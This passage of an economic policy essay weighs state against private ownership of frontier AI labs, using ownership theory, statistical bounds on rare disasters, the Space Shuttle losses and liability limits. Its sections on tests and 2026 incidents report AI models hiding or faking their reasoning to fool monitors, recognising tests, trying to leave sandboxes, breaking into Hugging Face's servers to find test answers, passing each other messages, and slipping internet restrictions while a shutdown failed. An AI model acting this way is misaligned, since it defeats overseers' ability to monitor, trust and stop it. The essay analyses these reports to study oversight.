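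The real loss would be smaller, since some safety work is visible. A lab can show an official that it has encrypted its models, or publish a method that other researchers can check. Many safety researchers also care about the work itself, which the model leaves out, but those motives compete with the rewards for speed. Hart and colleagues cite earlier work by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that strong incentives to pursue one objective, such as profit, can lead people to neglect others, such as quality. The published model avoids this problem by letting the two kinds of effort add up. An earlier version treated them as substitutes, so that time spent on one came at the expense of the other. That version seems closer to a lab where the same researchers and computing power could go to either. A strong reward for visible progress would then draw people away from hidden safety work,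 even if they would gladly have done it unpaid.

### Ownership as a right to look inside

So far we have assumed that the official knows equally little whether or not the state owns the lab. Schmidt (1995), in *Incomplete Contracts and Privatization*, rejects that assumption. He argues that access to inside information is a residual control right that comes with ownership, and that the owner cannot simply sign it away to an outsider. The owner controls the accounting system, including how the firm values its assets and what its divisions charge each other, so he can shape what outsiders learn. Schmidt's example is British Telecom. The British government presumably found it harder to get detailed information about the company once it was private.

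On this view, the fair comparison may be between a state owner who sees the harm and a private lab whose regulator does not. In the table's severe case, harm is then zero under state ownership and 300 under private ownership. This is probably the model's strongest theoretical argument for a state lab, and it depends entirely on whether owning a lab lets an official see what its staff see.

Schmidt also finds a drawback to the government knowing a firm's costs. In his model, a manager can make an effort that raises the chance that the firm's costs will be low. A government that owns the firm sees its costs, then chooses the best level of output and pays for it. The manager is on a fixed wage and expects the government to pay either way, so he makes no extra effort. A government that has sold the firm does not know its costs and has to get the owner to reveal them. If it paid every firm that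 claimed high costs, a low-cost firm would make the same claim. So it orders less than the ideal output from a firm that reports high costs, which makes a false claim less profitable, and it lets a low-cost firm keep some profit for reporting honestly. The owner-manager works to earn that profit, though he still makes less effort than would be best for society. *The costs and benefits of privatization*, a separate article by Schmidt on the same theme, describes a sale as a way for the government to make a believable threat to cut subsidies if costs are high, but the firm's output is then no longer at the ideal level.

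However, the hidden fact in Schmidt is a cost, and a firm's accounts record costs but not harm to quality. An official who took over a lab would get its ledgers, code and internal messages, but he would learn about the engineer's alarming result only if he knew where to look or somebody told him.

The public manager has a reason not to tell the official about the harm. In the example with 50 cents of harm per dollar, the manager gains 25 if the official never sees the harm and 6.25 if he does. The private owner gains 100 either way, so in the model he has nothing to hide from the official. A real private lab does, because the official could respond with a new rule. But the comparison shows that public ownership would not by itself make a lab's staff open with the people above them. It would give the official the right to ask about harm and to dismiss a manager who lied, rights that a regulator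 may not have.

### Why bargains fail when one side knows more

The calculations above keep the standard model's assumption that the official and the manager always reach a deal. Schmitz objects to this assumption in his 2023 reconsideration of the theory and attributes it to the premise that both sides always know the same things.

When both sides have the same information, each knows what the other stands to gain, so they never miss a deal that would benefit both. If an incentive contract, which ties pay to results, also settles how hard the manager works, the owner's right to decide has no further effect. Under private information, deals that would benefit both sides can fail. Schmitz shows that how they fail depends on who owns the assets, so ownership matters even when incentive contracts are feasible.

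A small example, not from his paper, shows how the failures can differ. Suppose skipping a test does 100 of harm, and the official knows this. The lab's saving from skipping it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200, and only the lab knows the figure. Skipping the test is best when the saving is above 100, which is half the time. The official makes the lab a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

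A private lab is free to skip the test unless the official pays the lab to run it. A higher offer is more likely to be accepted but costs more, and the official's best offer is 50. Labs that would save between 50 and 100 by skipping the test turn this offer down and skip it, although the harm is greater than the saving. The manager of a state-owned lab needs permission to skip the test, and the official can charge for it by lowering the manager's wage. The official's best price is 150. Managers who would save between 100 and 150 find this too expensive and run the test, although skipping it would have been worthwhile.

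| | Chance that the lab skips the test | Average harm | Average loss from failed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | 1/2 | 50 | 0 |
| Private ownership | 3/4 | 75 | 6.25 |
| State ownership | 1/4 | 25 | 6.25 |

Private ownership leads to too many shortcuts and state ownership to too few. Both lose the same amount of money because the numbers are symmetrical, but the private lab does three times as much harm as the state lab.

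Schmitz's 2023 result bears on the argument that good regulation could make public ownership unnecessary. A government could reward a lab for things that an auditor can verify, such as the number of tests it runs or the computing power it gives to safety research. But if the lab knows more than the government, these rewards do not necessarily make public and private ownership equivalent. The result does not show which form is better. It also depends on ruling out the more elaborate contracts that economists have designed to overcome private information, which Hart says are not seen in practice. Some of the theory's founders have moved closer to Schmitz's position. In 2008 Hart and John Moore wrote that the traditional emphasis on investments made before bargaining "seems overplayed", and suggested that failures after the contract is signed may be essential to explaining how firms are organised.

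### Expertise and access

Private information can also strengthen the case for leaving a lab with its present owners, although one economic argument favors state ownership. In 2001 the economists Besley and Ghatak studied projects that two parties both invest in and care about, such as a school supported by a government and a charity. They concluded that the party that values the project more should own it, regardless of which is better at the work. If safety is treated as such a project, the state should own the lab because it cares more about the public than shareholders do.

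*Optimal Ownership of Public Goods under Asymmetric Information* (Schmitz, 2021) shows that this conclusion depends on each party knowing how much the other values the good. In Schmitz's model, each party knows only its own valuation, and one makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer that the other sometimes refuses. After a refusal, the owner can still use his own contribution, but the other party's is lost. It therefore becomes important that the owner is the party whose contribution is cheaper to produce.

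His formulas show how large an advantage in skill the lab would need to justify private ownership. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the state values safety highly and an 80% chance that the lab does. The state should then own the lab unless safety work costs the state more than about 2.3 times what it costs the lab. If the lab's chance is only 60%, the threshold rises to about 7.4 times. These figures apply his model to an invented case, and the model requires both chances to be above one half, so it does not cover a lab that probably doesn't care about safety. But they suggest that private labs' expertise is a strong argument for private ownership only if the labs care about safety nearly as much as the state does.

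A government might also get some of an owner's knowledge without becoming the owner. Schmitz's (2025) *Public-Private Partnerships, Asymmetric Information, and Incomplete Contracts* compares ordinary procurement with a partnership in which officials help run the project. His examples include placing government scientists in a vaccine company's research team. In both, the project later needs changes and the contractor privately learns what they will cost, but the government can pay to find out only in the partnership.

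Suppose the change is a new safeguard worth 100 to the public, and its cost to the lab is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A government outside the project, which does not know the cost, does best by offering 50. The lab then won't build the safeguard if it costs more than 50, even though it would still be worth building. The average total gain is 37.5 out of a possible 50. A government inside the project could learn the cost, pay exactly that amount, and always get the safeguard. This raises the average total gain by 12.5, minus the cost of finding out.

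But the government's own gain at that point is 25, because it also takes the 12.5 that the contractor would have kept as profit. It will therefore investigate at any cost up to 25, even though an investigation that costs more than 12.5 wastes money overall. The contractor expects this and demands a higher price at the start, so the government bears the waste. When an investigation costs between 12.5 and 25, the government is better off at arm's length, where it cannot investigate. The waste is a loss of money rather than safety, and a government that feared a catastrophe might gladly pay it. Still, in the model, closer access is worth having only if it is reasonably cheap, and few people can read a lab's research well enough to judge it.

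### When nobody knows

In each of these models, somebody knows the relevant fact. The charity knows how good its service is, and the contractor knows what a change will cost. A government can therefore pay for the information, let the informed party keep a profit for reporting truthfully, or make an offer whose refusal reveals something. None of this works when nobody knows the fact. An official who put his own scientists into the lab would pay the full cost of access and learn that the staff did not know either.

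For the same reason, Schmitz's findings about private information do not apply here. Deals fail in his models because one side suspects that the other is hiding information. That suspicion has no basis if the manager and the official are equally ignorant and both know it. If they also agree on an estimate of the harm and care only about expected outcomes, the standard model applies, with the expected harm in place of the actual harm. The state owner takes that estimate into account, while the private owner ignores it. Shared ignorance can therefore be closer to the case where both sides see the harm than to the case where only the lab does.

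When the owner cannot see the harm, the difficulty is estimating its probability. Suppose that a shortcut saves a lab $100 million and that the catastrophe it might contribute to would cost $10 trillion. A state owner should refuse the shortcut if it raises the probability of catastrophe by more than one in 100,000. If no experiment can distinguish one in 10,000 from one in a million, he must rely entirely on his prior belief, and the manager can neither correct nor mislead him. Two honest officials could reach opposite decisions about the same lab. The claim that unmeasurable risk makes ownership irrelevant rests on this problem, although a private owner still has no reason to estimate the risk at all.

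Shared ignorance is also partly a choice, because somebody decides whether to fund the research that might end it. The right to make that decision is a residual control right. A private owner who will not bear the harm gains little from learning how large it is, and a finding that others could later prove might cost him a great deal. A state owner would want to know if he were willing to act on the answer. His manager might not want to know, because in the example the manager earns four times as much when the official never sees the harm.

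## How much of AI risk an owner can observe

A state owner willing to act on the risk would still have to find out how dangerous a lab is. The natural place to start is the lab's record. The absence of a catastrophe so far proves very little, even though frontier labs have been building increasingly capable systems for several years.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that every year carries the same chance, p, of an AI catastrophe, and that one year has no effect on the next. The chance of n years in a row without a catastrophe is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long quiet spell is unlikely, so a quiet spell counts against large values of p. By convention, statisticians reject a value of p if it would produce so good a record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives is the 95% upper bound, which solves

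(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is about 3/n. This approximation is too inaccurate for short records, so the first two rows below use the exact formula.

| Years (or other trials) without an event | 95% upper bound on the risk per trial |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

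Showing in this way that the yearly risk is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 uneventful years. In the earlier example, a state owner had to refuse any shortcut that added more than 1 in 100,000 to the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. Showing that the total risk was even that low would take 300,000 uneventful years. The four uneventful years since OpenAI released ChatGPT rule out only a yearly risk above about 53%. Few people thought the risk was that high, so the record gives optimists and pessimists little reason to change their minds.

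Counting test runs instead of years does not help much, even though a lab may carry out hundreds of thousands of them. The upper bound on p, the chance of disaster per run, is the value at which n runs without a disaster had only a 5% chance of happening. At that value, the chance of at least one disaster in the next n runs is 95%. So after 100,000 safe runs, a lab still cannot rule out, at this standard of proof, a near-certain disaster in the next 100,000.

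The rule also assumes that the risk stays the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, and he rejects the idea that building it is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. If he is right, each new model changes the odds, and earlier years are weak evidence about later ones.

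Suppose the risk doubles every year. The expected total number of catastrophes to date is then only about twice this year's expected number, because the earlier years add a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. A record with no catastrophes rules out an expected total above 3. This year's expected number could therefore be as high as 1.5, which means a 78% chance of at least one catastrophe, and a longer record without catastrophes would not lower that bound.

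These bounds show only that the record cannot establish how large the risk is, so an owner has to look for other evidence. They are not estimates or forecasts.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA, the US space agency, was a state owner with this problem. It owned the shuttles, decided when they flew and could demand almost any document about them. On 28 January 1986, a rubber seal in one of the shuttle Challenger's booster rockets failed in the cold. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven crew members died.

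Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, contributed an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986). He wrote that people at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at anywhere from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

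NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a shuttle before the Challenger accident. The table compares how likely the programme's history was if each group was right.

| | If the risk was 1 in 100,000 | If the risk was 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 flights without a loss | 99.98% | 79% |
| At least one loss in 25 flights | 1 in 4,000 | 22% |
| At least two losses in 135 flights | about 1 in a million | 39% |

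Both groups would have expected the 24 safe flights. Someone who thought the managers and the engineers equally likely to be right before the first launch should have put the managers' chance at only 56% after the 24th. Rejecting the engineers' figure by the usual statistical standard would have taken about 300 safe flights, and the shuttles made 135 flights in 30 years. A single loss was far more informative, because it was a thousand times as likely under the engineers' figure as under the managers'. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and the final record was two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. By itself, that record is consistent with a risk per flight between roughly 1 in 550 and 1 in 19.

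Feynman used the record of other rockets to judge the shuttle's risk. He cited a range safety officer who had studied nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Without the early flights of new designs, the rate was about 1 in 50. Careful selection of parts might improve that to 1 in 100, but Feynman doubted that 1 in 1,000 was possible with the technology of the time. An outsider with these launch records could therefore have seen that the managers' figure was absurd. When NASA recalculated the risk near the end of the programme, it estimated about 1 in 10 for the early flights, so even the engineers had been too optimistic.

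Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the private company that made the boosters, did recognize the danger. The night before the accident, they advised against launching in the cold, but their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected. The people who made the final decision to launch worked for the owner and had the right to ask about the original advice, but the commission found that they had never heard about it.

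Feynman suspected that managers at NASA, a state agency, exaggerated the shuttle's reliability partly to keep government money coming. The public manager in the previous section has the same motive for hiding harm from the official. NASA's managers also passed up chances to learn about the damage to Columbia's wing, turning down engineers' requests for pictures while the shuttle was in orbit.

The shuttle case weakens Schmidt's argument that ownership brings inside information. Ownership gave NASA's leaders the right to the information, but it still had to pass through several layers of people who had reasons to soften it. The case also offers some hope, because the engineers' guess was much closer to the truth than the official figure. A state owner who had gone straight to them would have known roughly how dangerous the shuttle was. The same approach would work at an AI lab only if someone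 there could estimate the risk as well as those engineers did.

### What tests of AI systems leave out

Frontier AI has no track record comparable to the 2,900 rocket flights, so labs rely heavily on tests. A test is informative only if the system behaves in it as it would elsewhere. This is less certain for an AI model than for a rocket, because a model can sometimes detect that it is being tested.

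In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), Mills describes what more than two dozen people told Axios about internal debates at the two companies. Researchers had long checked models by reading the reasoning the models wrote out before answering. According to these sources, the most advanced internal models show less of that reasoning, and some have hidden it or produced a misleading version that would satisfy a human monitor. One researcher said that models much smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

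The sources are anonymous and the models are unreleased, so outsiders cannot check the account. But Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits of frontier developers, makes a similar complaint on the record in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Purser says that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do.

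This undermines the statistics as well as the monitoring. If a model can recognise a test, a thousand clean test runs put an upper bound only on how often it misbehaves when it detects one. Even a million more such runs would not show how often it misbehaves the rest of the time.

Even measuring what a model can do has become difficult. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked with Anthropic's internal data from August to October for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

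METR's best-known measure rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In May 2026, METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Paying for a better set of tasks would fix this, but the measure would still cover only capability, and the risk also depends on what the model does with its abilities and who is using it.

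A lab reports its own tests in a system card, a document it publishes with a new model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* notes that, according to the card for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, the model tried to break out of its sandbox, the isolated environment used for testing, in 1.5% of test runs. Anthropic stressed that these tests were adversarial and that the model could not have completed the task any other way. This measurement is useful for comparing models, but nobody has a formula for turning it into the chance of a catastrophe, so somebody at the lab has to judge whether the result is acceptable.

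Outsiders then have to decide how much to trust that judgement. They can verify that a lab has published a risk report, but not that the report is honest. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the labs' risk reports for often revealing embarrassing and alarming things, but doubts that a law could specify such a report in a way that a lab could not game if it wanted to.

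Anthropic has given prospective shareholders a similar warning about its own knowledge. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company told them that flaws in one model could pass to its successors and be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them properly. Companies about to sell shares usually list every risk their lawyers can identify, so the filing is weak evidence that these problems have already happened. It does show that the company would not promise its future owners that it could detect such problems.

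Some people still estimate the risk as a number. AP notes that Amodei said last year that there was a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". That figure may be a reasonable summary of what he believes, but it isn't based on anything like the rocket data, and someone else with the same information could defend a very different one.

### What the labs noticed in 2026

The labs and others noticed a good deal of AI risk in 2026, which weakens the case that owners can observe none of it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the production servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of agents coordinated the attack, apparently to find the test's answers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, about a week before OpenAI publicly attributed it to its own models, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training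 company's latest AI model*.

The episode prompted Anthropic to review 141,000 past test runs, and it found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. That is about 1 case in 47,000 runs, a rate that could not be calculated from a record with no incidents. Anthropic could calculate it because break-ins are easy to define and leave traces that a reviewer can search for. Meta and Google also reported that models had hacked outside companies during tests. Google's cases dated from May, and it disclosed them in September after a newspaper inquired. An insider at Google could therefore have known about them months before the public did.

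Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* summarises OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, which found that the agents had been leaving each other messages since May. Nobody acted on this evidence for about two months. The same article describes a training run on 20 September in which a model got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

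Altman has admitted that OpenAI is behind in reading its own records. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* quotes him as saying that the company is trying to get a clear understanding from "petabytes of agent activity logs". A petabyte is a million gigabytes, so much of the relevant information may be on the company's computers without anyone knowing it. The terms "private information" and "shared ignorance" both describe this situation poorly, because the information is available to whoever makes the effort to find it.

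In late September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers voiced safety concerns, and said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. It also paused training of its most capable models after the failed shutdown. Both decisions show that a private lab can observe some dangers early enough to stop, and sometimes does, at a cost to its owners.

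Anthropic's delay is harder to interpret. In September, Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no particular incident or concern had prompted the delay and that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help with research on later ones.

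Neither the start nor the end of the delay depends on a measurement. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop altogether if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. thezvi objects that Amodei gives no reason to think he would find out in time. The objection seems fair, since the promise is only as useful as Anthropic's ability to detect the danger.

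The delay does provide some evidence about incentives. Amodei called it substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. On the day of the announcement, eleven days after Anthropic first sold shares to the public, its share price rose 15.9%. Other news may explain the rise, and one day's trading is weak evidence, but shareholders did not punish the company for waiting.

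Security flaws are the part of the risk that Anthropic can count most easily. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company used AI to help find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that Amodei considers this typical of the industry. Before the search, these flaws were unobserved, and the company had presumably been operating with many of them for some time. The count depends as much on how hard Anthropic looked as on how secure its systems were, and it doesn't show how many flaws remain.

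### Near misses and the worst outcomes

None of these events has led to a catastrophe. The Free Press Journal, citing Axios, reports that the labs and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of which are not known to have caused real harm. Many of the incidents came from tests in which the labs deliberately provoked bad behaviour. It would be useful to know whether so many small failures help predict a very large one.

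Engineers who study rare disasters often work from small failures. They divide a disaster into steps, such as a part breaking, a warning system missing it, and the operator failing to react. The early steps happen often enough to count, and the engineers multiply the chances of the steps to estimate the chance of the whole sequence. An AI lab could do the same for a model trying to escape, a monitor failing to detect it, and a shutdown failing. The September incident at OpenAI provides one observation for such a calculation, in which the monitor worked, the automatic shutdown failed, and the people succeeded.

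Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the steps fail independently. Suppose three safeguards stand between a misbehaving model and mass harm, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts. But a single cause might defeat all three once in 10,000 attempts, such as a model capable enough to deceive the monitor and disable the shutdown. The real chance would then be about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Testing the safeguards one at a time would not reveal this, because each would still fail about once in 100 attempts.

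The 3/n rule can also be applied to the incidents. If 30,000 of them had passed without a catastrophe, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 incidents of that kind leads to one. That is more informative than the four years without a catastrophe. But the bound applies to each incident, and a rate close to it would still mean about a 95% chance of a catastrophe in the next 30,000. Most of the past incidents were also minor and involved weaker models than those to come.

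The shuttle's near misses were more useful than this, though mainly for finding out what was wrong. Hot gas had eroded the booster seals on several flights before Challenger. Feynman describes how officials saw that one seal had eroded only a third of the way through and concluded that they had a safety factor of three. He replied that the seals were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion meant that the officials did not understand what was happening. Columbia was lost after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing during launch, and investigators found that foam had come loose on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which they had pictures. Both faults had appeared repeatedly without causing a disaster, and each safe landing made managers less worried about them.

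OpenAI had not meant its agents to coordinate an attack on an outside company. On Feynman's reasoning, the Hugging Face episode therefore shows that OpenAI did not understand how its training would affect them, regardless of how close they came to causing serious harm. OpenAI's staff have seen more of the evidence than anyone outside the company, yet they disagree about what it implies. The Free Press Journal says that some regard the episode as a one-off, while other executives and researchers have limited confidence that they can prevent all problematic behaviour.

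Near misses of this kind are also relevant to only some catastrophes. They provide some evidence about models that act outside their instructions, but little about the risk that a person will use a released model, working exactly as its makers intended, to help build a weapon. A lab might see no warning before the first serious attempt.

The trend in near misses is also hard to interpret. A fall in incidents next year could mean that the labs made their models safer, or that the models got better at avoiding notice, as Mills' sources fear. A rise could mean that the models are less safe, or that reviewers read more of the logs. An owner could tell these cases apart only by checking how good the monitoring was, for instance by planting known failures and counting how many the monitors caught. Even that would not show how well the monitors perform against a model that behaves differently when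 it recognises a test.

### What staff see and what an owner would see

An outside owner would start out knowing much less than the people who work at a lab. The METR assessment shows how much less, because three groups had different access to the same facts. Anthropic's researchers had access to everything. METR's researchers had access to internal data, scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. The public saw the report. Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential from it, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the removals and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material.

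Anthropic's reasons for the redactions were partly about safety. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing what is speeding up its AI development would show other developers how to go faster. If he is right, withholding this information makes the public safer, and a state owner would face the same choice about what to publish.

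*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Nobody had lied, but the public version would have left readers with a more reassuring impression than the private one.

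The speed-up in AI development is hard to see from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear once unreleased models are included. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. A regulator who judged Anthropic by its products would therefore have been several months behind, in an industry where the leading firms are only a few months apart.

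A state that owned Anthropic could read the private risk report, the redacted passages and the results for every unreleased model, which is much more than a regulator or a minority shareholder gets. The state might obtain much of this without ownership by placing evaluators inside the lab, an arrangement Anthropic and OpenAI have both now promised. thezvi says the evaluators have not received the full employee-like access they were promised, because the labs have intellectual property to protect. This is roughly what Schmidt would predict, since a private owner who lets outsiders in still decides what they can see.

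Even full access would not remove the uncertainty that insiders share. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to combine it. Infobae reports that METR found no obstacle likely to slow progress over the next twelve months, but that its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment and that METR has no confidence in this conclusion. This uncertainty concerned the speed of research, which is much easier to measure than the chance of a catastrophe.

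Asking the staff would not be reliable either. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. A minister who visited the lab and talked to its engineers might well have left with the figure of 12, although METR's estimate for the company as a whole was about 2.

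Still, staff opinion is probably the best guide to danger an owner could get, as it was at NASA, and executives may not be passing it on. Employees at several frontier companies told Mills that their executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks, and some feared that the executives would put profits first. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that it may hold back even when that puts it at a disadvantage. A state owner could bypass the executives and ask the researchers in confidence. But the researchers seem to agree less than the shuttle's engineers did. For all their errors, the engineers gave Feynman figures that were fairly close to one another and far from the managers'. The researchers who spoke to Mills agree that nobody has yet found a technical way to control the most advanced models, but some think the problem is fixable and others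 think the companies should stop training new models entirely.

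## Harms larger than any owner can pay for

Even if the researchers agreed and could tell an owner the exact chance that his next model would cause a catastrophe, he would still need a reason to act on it. A private owner in the standard model has none, because no contract covers the harm. But a catastrophe is much easier to prove in court than a skipped test, so the law could make him pay for it afterwards. An owner who expected to pay for all the harm would weigh it as society does, so the state would not have to take over his lab to make him careful.

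That remedy works only for harms the owner can afford. Hart and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that both sides can always pay what they owe and that extra cost cutting never does more damage than it saves. Their model needs the first assumption because one side pays the other to accept or drop a change, which fails when the payer runs out of money. It needs the second because it compares owners partly by how many worthwhile savings they find. If a shortcut that earns $50 billion puts trillions at risk, the harm far exceeds the savings, and the comparison depends almost entirely on who bears the harm.

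### An owner who can lose only what he has

Lawyers call someone judgment-proof if he cannot pay what a court orders. A driver who owns $10,000 and causes a $1 million accident loses $10,000, so the law gives him no more reason to be careful than if the accident had cost $10,000. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal economist Steven Shavell concluded that people disregard any liability beyond their assets. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies this conclusion to start-ups that have very little money and sell automated legal advice to thousands of customers. A rich company is in the same position if it causes more harm than it can pay for.

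Suppose a lab can release a new model now or test it first. The release is worth V = $50 billion to the lab and, for simplicity, the same to society. The model has a p = 2% chance of being dangerous, in which case releasing it causes a disaster that costs H = $5 trillion. The owner has W = $1 trillion to lose.

| | Owner | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from release | $50bn | $50bn |
| Expected loss from a disaster | $20bn | $100bn |
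| Value of releasing untested | +$30bn | −$50bn |
| Value of releasing only after a perfect test | +$49bn | +$49bn |
| Value of the test | $19bn | $49bn |

With a perfect test, the lab releases the model only if it is safe, which happens 98% of the time, for an expected gain of $49 billion. Without the test, the owner would release the model and expect to make $30 billion, so the test is worth $19 billion to him. This equals p(W − V), because in the 2% of cases where the test finds a danger, he keeps his $1 trillion and gives up the $50 billion. Without a test, society does best to hold the model back and gain nothing, so the test is worth $49 billion to society. If nobody can stop the owner from releasing an untested model, the test is worth $99 billion to society, because the alternative is an expected loss of $50 billion.

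The owner will therefore pay for a test that costs $15 billion but not for one that costs $30 billion. If W is less than V, he won't pay for any test, because even if he knew that the model would cause a disaster, he would gain more from releasing it than he could lose. This assumes that he keeps the $50 billion, for instance because the lab has already paid it out as dividends. If a court could recover that money too, a test would always be worth something to an owner with anything to lose.

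The example also shows when the choice of owner matters. The owner releases an untested model if p is below V/W, which is 5%, but society would want him to do so only if p is below V/H, which is 1%. They disagree only when p is between 1% and 5%. If the disaster would cost $50 trillion instead, society's limit falls to 0.1%, but the owner's stays at 5%. A larger disaster therefore widens the range of p in which a private owner takes risks that society would refuse.

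Real tests are imperfect. A test that detects half of all dangerous models is worth $9.5 billion to the owner, who releases every model that passes. Society should still hold back a model that passes, because the remaining risk slightly outweighs the gain. A weak test can therefore be worth buying for the lab, even though its only value to society is to limit the damage from a release that should not have happened.

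Shavell found that the problem is less severe when the law holds a company liable only if it was careless. A lab that ran the required test would then owe nothing even if a disaster followed, so running the test would protect the whole $1 trillion. In the example, this raises the weak test's value to the owner from $9.5 billion to $19.5 billion. But a court would have to decide what a careful lab would have done. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that American courts need not accept an industry's usual practice as careful enough. In a 1932 case, operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver breached the duty of care, even though tugs commonly lacked one, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo. A court could similarly fault a lab for skipping a test that all its rivals also skipped, provided somebody had designed the test.

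A smaller effect works in the opposite direction. In a disaster, the company would lose any money it had not spent on precautions, so precautions cost it slightly less than they appear to. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, attributes this point to the economist Randolph Beard and, following Shavell, notes that it matters little for unlikely disasters. With a 2% risk, the discount is at most two cents on the dollar. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, also cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect, and one in which compulsory insurance helped.

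### How much a lab can lose

Anthropic is the easiest lab to value because it has just sold shares. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that it was worth about $2 trillion during its first day of trading, counting all the shares it may have to issue.

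Shareholders could lose all of that, but disaster victims could not collect it, because most of the value is expected future profit, which would disappear with the company. Anthropic's cash and investments are much smaller. According to thezvi, its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors, lists $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. The new shares it sold in November brought in about $79 billion more before fees. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that it has also committed to pay for more than $450 billion of computing by 2030 and another $450 billion by 2045. If the suppliers claimed all of that money after a $5 trillion disaster, and split Anthropic's cash and investments with the victims in proportion to what each was owed, the victims would get less than four cents on the dollar.

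The loss to shareholders matters more for prevention than the payment to victims does. The table below shows how the owner's calculation changes with the amount he can lose.

| Amount the owner can lose | Value to him of releasing untested | Value to him of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| $20bn | $49.6bn | Nothing |
| $132bn (Anthropic's cash and investments in June) | $47.4bn | $1.6bn |
| $1tn | $30bn | $19bn |
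| $1.5tn (Anthropic at its offer price) | $20bn | $29bn |
| $2.5tn | Nothing | $49bn |

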